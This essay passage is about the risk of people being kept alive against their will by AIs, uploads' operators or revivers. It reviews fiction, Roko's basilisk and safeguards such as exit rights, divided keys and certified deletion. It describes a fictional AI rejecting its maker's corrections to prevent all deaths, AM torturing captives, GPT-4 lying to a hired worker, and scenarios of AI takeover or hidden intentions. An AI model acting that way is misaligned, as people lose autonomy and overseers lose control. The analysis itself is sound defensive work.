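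In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994), a programmer called Lawrence builds an AI on the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and this takes priority over obeying orders. After a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio, the AI refuses to appear with him in public again, even when he says he will order it to, which leaves him annoyed but rather proud.

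The AI then discovers how to control matter and finds Caroline, a dying woman of 106, in a nearby hospital. It restarts her heart and removes the painkiller that a nurse has given her by mistake. Her pain comes back, but the AI doesn't know that. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that ageing will kill everyone "unless something was done to stop it".

Lawrence tries to limit what the AI can do. It accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds. It rejects a third, against using technology to manipulate people's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with saving Caroline. The AI puts preventing harm ahead of obeying people and accepting corrections from its maker, so people cannot choose to die. Later in the novel, people die for sport and the AI brings them back every time.

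### Hatred, business and punishment

In Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a military computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tormented for 109 years. AM hates humans because they gave it a mind but almost no way to use it. It keeps its prisoners from ageing and steps in when they try to die. But it has no backups from which to revive the dead, so four of the five escape by dying when AM is too slow to stop them. AM then changes the narrator's body so that he can never escape the same way.

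In *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm written as an encyclopaedia article, nobody hates the victim, Miguel Acevedo. His brain scan is the first that anyone could run on a computer, and people copy it and put the copies to work. Each copy starts from the same moment, so if one refuses or wears out, its user can start another that knows nothing about what happened to the first. Acevedo comes to wish that every copy could be deleted, but too many people have the file.

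*White Christmas*, a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, begins with a similar product. A company copies a customer's mind into a small device so that the copy can run her home. The copy refuses, so a technician makes her experience months with nothing to do in a matter of seconds, until she agrees. Later, an officer leaves the copy of a murder suspect running over Christmas at 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day. Neither copy can switch itself off, because whoever holds the device controls the program.

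Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010) describes societies that send the stored minds of some of their dead to virtual hells. Defenders say the hells make the living behave. Dying in a hell frees no one, because the operators can revive the person. In one hell, the ruler allows a prisoner to give one other prisoner a real death each day, so that hope will make the rest suffer more.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), uploaded people are trapped only if someone deliberately removes their ability to end their own program. These uploads, called Copies, can normally do this, and many do so soon after waking. The novel opens with a Copy of a man named Paul Durham who tries to stop and finds that he can't. The living Durham has disabled the command because his earlier Copies used it.

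### What the writers meant and who has cited them

Stories about protective machines have influenced AI safety. Yudkowsky used both Williamson's and Williams's as warnings. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams later discussed work by people planning for superintelligence and used it to criticise a character in his own novel. He wrote that the novel's AI has no ethical system beyond satisfying immediate human wants, and that Lawrence's real failure was to build something he could not fix.

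Near the start of a 2017 talk on s-risks, Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute, told the story of the murder suspect's copy from *White Christmas* to help his audience imagine suffering that severe on a vastly larger scale. This seems a reasonable use of fiction, since he used the episode to illustrate severity and not as evidence that anyone would build the device.

Fiction also comes up in discussions of cryonics. *Survey*, an online thread, asked for the worst plausible stories in which cryonics works, ranked by badness multiplied by likelihood. One reply adapted Ellison's title, and others mentioned stories by Egan, C. J. Cherryh and Warren Ellis. Another reply described an AI that gets most of ethics right but insists that "death is bad". It keeps millions of copies of a person alive on as few resources as possible, and the copies are bored for billions of years.

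The person who started the thread thought a well-meaning scientist who spent 1,000 years tinkering with a damaged mind was 10 to 100 times more likely than a rich sadist who tortured revived people. They would have put the ratio above 100 if many of their female friends had not told them about experiencing sexual violence. Whatever the right ratio, what people do to each other now is better evidence about cruelty than anything in Ellison's fiction.

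Several of these writers were not trying to forecast. qntm has said that *Lena* is really about businesses that treat workers as a service and keep their humanity out of sight, rather than about uploading. Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, makes a related point in an article discussed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He thinks a large company is the closest thing to a machine that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences. On a book website, azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes Williamson's worry, after the atomic bombings of Japan, that inventions made with "the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run".

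Williams expects a real superintelligence to be more limited than his fictional one. He says an AI might find uses of physics that people have missed, but it cannot use physics that doesn't exist. He thinks such an AI would still make mistakes, with consequences that would grow with its power.

### Roko's basilisk

One horror story about AI began as an argument. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted it on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. It went roughly like this:

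1. A future AI that wants to help humanity would prefer to have existed sooner, because people die while they wait for it.
2. If people today expected it to punish anyone who had known about it and not helped to build it, some of them would help.
3. So the AI might adopt a policy of punishing those people, or simulated copies of them if they had died.

The threat in the argument applies only to people who have heard of it, so the argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

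Roko's argument has a serious weakness. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can make it exist sooner, so punishing people would use resources and gain nothing. Roko's answer relied on an unusual kind of decision theory, in which the AI keeps to a policy because people in the past could predict that it would. But nobody today can predict the decisions of a particular future superintelligence in nearly enough detail. A person who ignores such threats also gives the AI no reason to make them. Even if these problems could be solved, the AI would have to be willing to torture people while caring about humanity, and a simulated copy might not be the person who had heard the threat.

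Yudkowsky reacted angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. This made it look as though the forum's members believed the argument and were hiding it. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought the argument worked, and had objected to someone publishing an idea they believed could hurt readers. The ban made a better story than the argument, and many people heard about the ban first. The argument badly frightened some readers, though it gave them no good reason to be afraid.

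Accounts of real experiments can also lose important details as people retell them. An article in Quanta Magazine describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the AI model GPT-4 had failed a puzzle meant to keep out robots, then hired a man to solve it and lied to him about having poor eyesight. GPT-4 did make up the excuse, but researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. The article concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI resisting shutdown unless people tell it to, but a few misleading retellings are not enough to establish that.

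### How a good story can mislead

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky called it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence. A novelist has to choose one detailed course of events, and chooses it because it makes a good story. Nobody has observed those events, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen. Yudkowsky thought a film could mislead even people who knew it was invented. They might start from the film's version of events, adjust too little for its exaggerations, and never consider futures that no film had shown them.

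Detail adds to the problem. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

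Professional forecasters made the same mistake when they gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have since found that far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many women out of a hundred like Linda fit each description, so it depends partly on the wording.

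A reader of Ellison could make the same mistake. "A computer that hates humanity keeps five people alive underground for 109 years" may seem more believable than "someone keeps people alive against their will", but the first is only one way for the second to happen. A contributor to *Survey* used this reasoning against a story in which future people keep revived people in a zoo to punish them for the damage their generation did to the planet. The contributor listed conditions the story required, including that future people punished individuals for the acts of a whole generation and that criminals had no rights. They thought these conditions were already enough to make the story very unlikely.

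There is little direct evidence of how fiction affects beliefs about AI. In a 2018 survey experiment, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger when the researchers reminded people of these films before asking for their views. However, people who already disliked such weapons may have been drawn to the films. There appears to be no similar study of the fear of being kept alive.

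### What a story can show about a rule

Kobiela quotes Lem as saying that humanity would one day have to solve the problems in *Observation on the Spot*, but that he could not discuss them in the abstract and had to present them as something that had already happened somewhere. A story can show what a rule would do in cases that the people who wrote the rule never considered. If the result in one of those cases is terrible, the rule has a fault, however unlikely the case is.

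Fiction can show that a rule is dangerous only if the rule causes the terrible result. Kobiela treats Lem's novel as a thought experiment, in which the outcome should follow from the starting assumptions. Many Luzanians are desperate to escape the ethicsphere, but Lem also gave them a peculiar political system and machines that leave them little useful work. Any of these might explain their unhappiness, so it is weak evidence against the ethicsphere. Lem declined to say whether the ethicsphere's protection was worth having.

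*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* passes this test because the rule would fail even without the plot's unlikely events. In the novel, a company discovers signals that travel faster than light, and an AI uses them to gain control over all matter in a few minutes. Lawrence could try to cut its power but can't bring himself to do it. An AI will refuse to let anyone die if it must not allow harm through inaction, counts every death as harm, puts this duty above people's wishes and is able to prevent death. This doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such an AI. One possible repair is to let a competent person's refusal override the duty.

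People can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because the plot is absurd. Suppose an AI with a rule like this does one day trap people. If the novel's version depends on four details, each with a one in ten chance given those before it, the chance that events match the novel is only one in 10,000. Someone who decides the plot is impossible should therefore lower their estimate of the danger by only 0.01%.

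The scenario in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* depends heavily on its details. The AI, AM, traps people because it hates them, and Ellison explains the hatred as the rage of a prisoner, which is a human motive. He gives no reason to expect it in a real AI, and an indifferent AI would probably not keep anyone captive. The story does contain one useful warning, which would apply to any controller. Four of the prisoners escape by dying only because AM lacks the technology to revive them, not because it respects any right to die.

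## Can a right to exit be made to hold?

A right to exit protects people only if somebody can make the controller respect it, or if the technology prevents the controller from violating it. Philosophers and lawyers have begun to propose rights for digital people, and cryptographers have worked on ways to prove that someone has deleted a file. Most of this work would help uploads, while a person whose body repaired itself endlessly would depend mainly on the law and on finding somebody willing to remove the repair machinery.

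### Rights on paper

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list problems that governments may have to solve quickly if AI greatly speeds up research, including how to treat digital people. Because anyone with a saved copy could easily "resurrect" a digital person, they suggest considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently and a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. They also mention an option to be turned off.

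A court could make the operator honour the option to be turned off, because the person would still be there to ask for it. The ban on reloading is harder to enforce, since the person it protects has gone. A prosecutor, or a regulator with the power to inspect data centres, would have to act against whoever ran the copy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) proposes that AI persons name an agent in advance to represent them while they are switched off, and that the government keep a list of these agents. If June Ana had named one, the agent could have asked a court to stop the operator from starting her January backup.

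The wording of the ban would matter too. January Ana never objected to anything, so a ban on reloading "copies that objected" would still let an operator restart her. The ban should cover every earlier state of a person who has left, unless she said otherwise. A right to leave "certain conditions" also needs a definition, or an operator might move a resident from one virtual world to another and claim to have satisfied it.

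Other recent proposals would protect digital beings from deletion, which could conflict with a right to exit. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for prosecuting the deletion of a digital agent as a crime. Alexander and Simon adopt the working hypothesis that AI persons would have a fundamental right to continuity of existence, including protection from permanent deletion. Both works are about AI systems, but a legislature might well write one law for AI systems and human uploads. If that law made continuity what Feinberg called a mandatory right, an operator who deleted Ana at her own request would commit a crime. A clause allowing people to waive the right would remove the conflict.

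Alexander and Simon argue that switching a system off does not breach its right to continuity as long as somebody keeps its data, because the system can be restarted. They want governments to be able to stop a dangerous AI without destroying it. But suspension is inadequate for someone who wants to die, because they too could be restarted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some rights could make it easier for AIs to take over by giving them more legitimate power. A right to exit seems fairly safe in this respect, since anyone who uses it gives up whatever power they had. The right to own computing resources, which *Against Coercion* also proposes, seems riskier.

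Drafters can easily declare a right and forget to say who will apply it. In the 40 constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko had AI models write, 86 clauses dealt with ending an agent, but only 18 specified who could do it. An operator could also move its servers to a country without the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think welfare rights for AI systems would probably need international agreement, because otherwise the rights might simply give an advantage to countries that ignored them. People who fear being reconstructed from records have even less protection. According to *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), the law has yet to recognise a digital "right to be dead".

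### Why a deletion is hard to prove

Suppose a court orders an operator to delete Ana, and the operator reports that it has. An inspector can disprove the report by finding a copy, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the report is true. Copying ordinary data leaves the original unchanged, so no test can reveal how many copies exist. A copy might be on a broken drive awaiting repair, in an automatic backup abroad, or at a former employee's home.

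Even an honest operator could fail to delete every copy of a person. Suppose each deletion has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others. The operator would delete all the copies 90% of the time if there were 10, but only 37% of the time if there were 100. To have a 99% chance of deleting all 100, it would need a 99.99% chance of success with each one. The failures might not be independent, since one faulty command could miss many copies, and the calculation assumes that the operator knows how many copies there are. Keeping fewer copies would help, but it would also make it easier to lose someone by accident.

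The law could control the running of copies more easily than their storage, because running a mind takes computing power and creates somebody who may complain. July Ana did not complain because she did not know what had happened, so operators should have to tell restored people if an earlier version of them asked to leave. An operator already breaking the law would probably ignore this rule too.

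### Dividing the key

An operator could store Ana only in encrypted form, so that nobody could read her data without a key. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless. But a single keyholder might refuse to destroy it, or might lose it while Ana still wanted to live.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several people. Suppose Ana wants any three of her five trustees to be able to recover the key. Her computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each trustee a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the parabola, and therefore the key. Two points are compatible with every possible crossing, so two trustees together learn nothing about the key.

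To leave, Ana needs at least three trustees to destroy their shares. If each complies with probability 0.9, independently, her exit succeeds 99.1% of the time. If each has a 0.01 chance of losing their share by accident, she is lost about once in 100,000 cases. Other ways of dividing the key do worse on one side or the other:

| Trustees needed to recover the key | Shares to destroy for exit | Exit succeeds | Person lost by accident |
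|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |

Real trustees might not act independently. If all five lived in one country, a single court order could forbid them all to comply. They could also keep secret copies of their shares, so Ana would still have no proof. But she would have to trust only three people rather than everyone who had ever held her file. Three trustees who wanted her dead could also destroy their shares without being asked.

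The greatest weakness is that the operator normally has to decrypt Ana to run her. If it saves even one decrypted copy, it no longer matters what the trustees do. A divided key can therefore protect a backup that has never been decrypted, but it offers little protection to a person who has been living on the operator's computers.

### Running a mind that the owner cannot read

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how an upload might run on a computer whose owner could not read or alter her. She would live in a virtual home that she controlled, and could pause herself for as long as she liked, or permanently. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble the person and the home together, hiding how the program works while still letting it run.

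This alone would not stop the owner from saving the scrambled program and restarting it from a point before the pause. To prevent that, Christiano proposes a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter. The program accepts a new input only if the device has signed it with the next number, and the device uses each number once. To give an old snapshot different experiences, the owner would need a new signature with a number that the device had already used.

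Christiano's design is meant to prevent people from copying or rewinding an upload without permission, but it would also help protect a right to exit. If Ana destroyed the device, no copy could have any new experience, so nobody would have to find the copies. An owner who had recorded every signed input could still replay the life she had already lived. It is unclear whether that would bring her back or only repeat her past, but she might reasonably object to it.

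Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows a program by a factor of about 10 billion, so one second of Ana's experience would take more than 300 years to compute. He thinks better methods might reduce the factor to two, but he also finds 10,000 plausible. He expects most digital people will never have this protection.

It could also fail in several ways. Somebody might break the cryptography, or find a flaw in the home by sending it trillions of malicious messages. A persuasive owner might talk Ana into revealing her own code. Any copy made before she moved into the home would be unprotected. The device is another weak point. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* notes that people have broken many kinds of secure hardware. Christiano sketches a version that replaces the trusted device with a quantum computer, and gives at least 85% odds that the idea would work.

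### Quantum proof of deletion

Quantum physics allows a partial exception to the rule that nobody can prove a deletion. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted message to a locked safe. If Alice lends Bob a safe and he returns it unopened, she knows that he cannot read the contents, even if he later gets the key. She cannot know this if he returns an ordinary encrypted file, because he may have kept a copy. But nobody can reliably copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum file can work more like the safe.

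Their method uses qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits, which can be single particles of light. In outline, it works like this:

1. Alice writes a random bit on each qubit, either "upright" or "diagonally", and keeps the choice secret. Anyone who reads an upright bit diagonally, or a diagonal bit upright, gets a random answer and destroys the original.
2. She uses the upright bits to scramble her message and keeps a record of the diagonal bits as a check.
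3. To delete the message, Bob reads every qubit diagonally and sends Alice the results. This destroys the upright bits that he would need to unscramble it.
4. Alice compares his results with her record. If the diagonal bits match, apart from a few errors caused by noise, she can be confident that he will never read the message, even if he later gets the key.

If Bob cheated by reading everything upright, each of his answers about the diagonal bits would be a coin toss. With 100 diagonal bits, his chance of getting them all right would be about one in a million million million million million. Reading only a few qubits upright would not help him, because Alice mixes the upright bits together before using them. The proof assumes no limit on Bob's computing power, so a superintelligence could not get round it just by calculating faster. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports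 a laboratory demonstration with photons.

The method would help Ana much less than it helps Alice. Bob must not have the key until he has sent his results. If he has the key and the file together, he can read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid proof that he deleted it. An operator that has run Ana in the ordinary way has had both the key and the file. Certified deletion, like a divided key, therefore works only for a sealed backup, and only if nobody kept the scan it was made from. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes later schemes that combine certified deletion with computing on encrypted data. In principle, an operator might use something similar to run Ana's mind without being able to read it and then prove that it had deleted her, but nobody has come close to doing this with any mind.

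The size of a brain backup is another obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that storing a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, or 800 trillion bits, if each connection between neurons took one byte. Protection that no amount of computing power could break would need at least one qubit for every bit, and somebody would have to keep those qubits undisturbed for as long as the backup existed. An operator could instead protect only a short key this way, but Ana's exit would then depend on nobody ever breaking the ordinary encryption on her file.

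Ana cannot check proof of her own deletion, so someone else must. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the checker needs secret information (*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited*, 2021), so Ana would have to leave it with someone she trusted. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) includes a version whose proof anyone can check. Users without quantum equipment may have to accept weaker protection. If they upload their data through ordinary messages, the server can keep a record of the messages, so the deletion is unlikely to hold against someone with unlimited computing power (*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, 2026).

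### Out-clauses for preserved brains

A preserved brain is a single object that nobody can yet copy, so destroying it is far simpler than deleting every copy of a file. An online post, *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, proposes letting people who choose preservation add an "out-clause". This would list circumstances in which they want the organisation storing their brain to end the preservation, such as an imminent AI takeover or a malevolent dictator whose army is about to conquer the world. Its author accepts that no clause could eliminate the risk.

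Commenters raised several objections. The danger might arrive too suddenly for anyone to act, particularly if an AI had hidden its intentions. The organisation might misread the instructions, and vague ones could give corrupt staff an excuse. A new law might forbid staff to follow the instructions. If revival came thousands of years later, people might no longer understand the document's language. Revivers who wanted to hurt people would ignore the instructions.

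An out-clause could also deprive someone of a good future. One commenter would rather wait than die, because a terrible period might end and a better society might revive the people it found in storage. The same commenter suggested asking instead under what circumstances a person would want to be revived. This seems a useful addition, because an instruction such as "revive me only if I will be free to die" would keep the brain intact and stop an honest organisation from reviving someone too early. A dishonest one could still ignore the instruction and revive the person anyway.

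Suppose, as in the earlier gamble, that a preserved person has a 5% chance of a good revival and a 0.5% chance of a trap. An out-clause that prevented 60% of the traps but wrongly ended 10% of the good revivals would reduce the chance of a good revival to 4.5% and the chance of a trap to 0.2%. The clause would be worth adding if a trap was more than about 1.7 times as bad as a good revival was good. Someone who feared traps enough to consider refusing preservation would probably want it. If the clause prevented only 10% of the traps, because most came without warning, a trap would have to be at least ten times as bad as a good revival was good.

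### Preventing misuse of exit

A reliable exit could kill people who would have recovered from a crisis, or who chose to leave under pressure from others. A waiting period is the simplest protection. As an invented example, suppose 100 people ask to leave. Eighty are in a crisis and 20 have a settled wish, and half of the remaining crises end each month. About one person in a crisis would still be asking after six months, and probably none after a year. Extending the wait from one year to ten would protect hardly anyone else, but would make the other 20 people wait nine more years. Real crises do not end so regularly, and some return, so a waiting period cannot replace an assessment.

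For an upload, the law must also specify whether the waiting period is measured in the upload's own time or by the outside clock. If a virtual world ran 10,000 times faster than the world outside, a resident would experience a six-month wait by the outside clock as 5,000 years. If the wait were measured in her own time, the operator could prolong it forever by pausing her. The wait should run in her own time, but the operator should not be allowed to pause or slow her without her consent.

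Independent assessors would need to establish that the person was competent and that her wish was settled. Requiring two to agree would prevent some mistaken deaths but cause more mistaken refusals. If each wrongly approved 5% of people in a crisis, and their errors were independent, the pair would approve only 0.25%. But if each wrongly refused 10% of people with a settled wish, the pair would refuse 19%. An appeal to two new assessors would bring wrongful refusals below 4%.

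American courts decide how careful a procedure must be by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much extra safeguards would help, and the government's interest. Alexander and Simon would apply this approach to AI persons whom a government wanted to suspend for safety, giving them notice, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker, legal representation, reasons for the decision and an appeal. Applied to a right to exit, it would justify strict checks before an irreversible death. It would also count against long delays, since a mistaken refusal does more harm the longer it lasts.

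Alexander and Simon suggest that the government should perhaps have to justify each extension of a suspension. A similar rule would suit the right to exit. Once Ana had completed her wait and passed the assessment, anyone who wanted to keep her running would have to show why. Otherwise the hearings could be a formality.

Relatives may know about pressure that an assessor would miss, so they should be able to give evidence, but they should not have a veto. Shi and DiFranzo propose something similar for AI imitations of the dead. Affected people could ask for a review, but their objections would not all count equally.

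Coercion would be especially hard to detect in an upload. An operator that found Ana expensive to run could make her world unpleasant, or edit her mind to make her want to die. The assessor should therefore see a record of every change to her mind, and interview her on a computer that the operator does not control. Somebody should offer her a move to another operator before she dies. Neither her operator nor her relatives should profit from her death. Each of her trustees should also speak to her separately before destroying their share, because anyone who could forge her request could kill her.

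### Which controllers these measures would bind

The measures differ greatly in how much cooperation they need from the controller. This table lists them from most to least.

| Measure | Controllers it could bind | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods, assessments and appeals | A state that obeys its own courts, or a company under them | A controller that ignores the result |
| Right to exit and ban on reloading | The same, and some foreign companies if countries cooperate | Secret copies, or servers beyond the law's reach |
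| Out-clause | An honest organisation that still has the brain | Sudden change, a new law or theft of the brain |
| Divided key | A company or state that cannot reach three trustees | One decrypted copy |
| Secure home | A computer's owner, even a criminal one | Broken cryptography or hardware, persuasion or an earlier copy |
| Certified deletion of a sealed backup | Anyone who takes over after the deletion | A copy from before the sealing |

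A guardian AI is hard to place in the table. It would obey a right to exit if its makers had written one into its goals before it became powerful enough to resist changes. Otherwise, Ana could try to rely on trustees, but a superintelligence that sincerely believed she should live might persuade all five to keep their shares.

A hostile superintelligence would have no reason to obey a court, and it could probably find a flaw in a secure home or force trustees to hand over their shares. If it was already running Ana, none of these measures would reliably free her. It could not recover her backups if people had destroyed every copy before it took control, though it might try to reconstruct her from records. Her best protection would be for people to prevent such an AI from gaining control.
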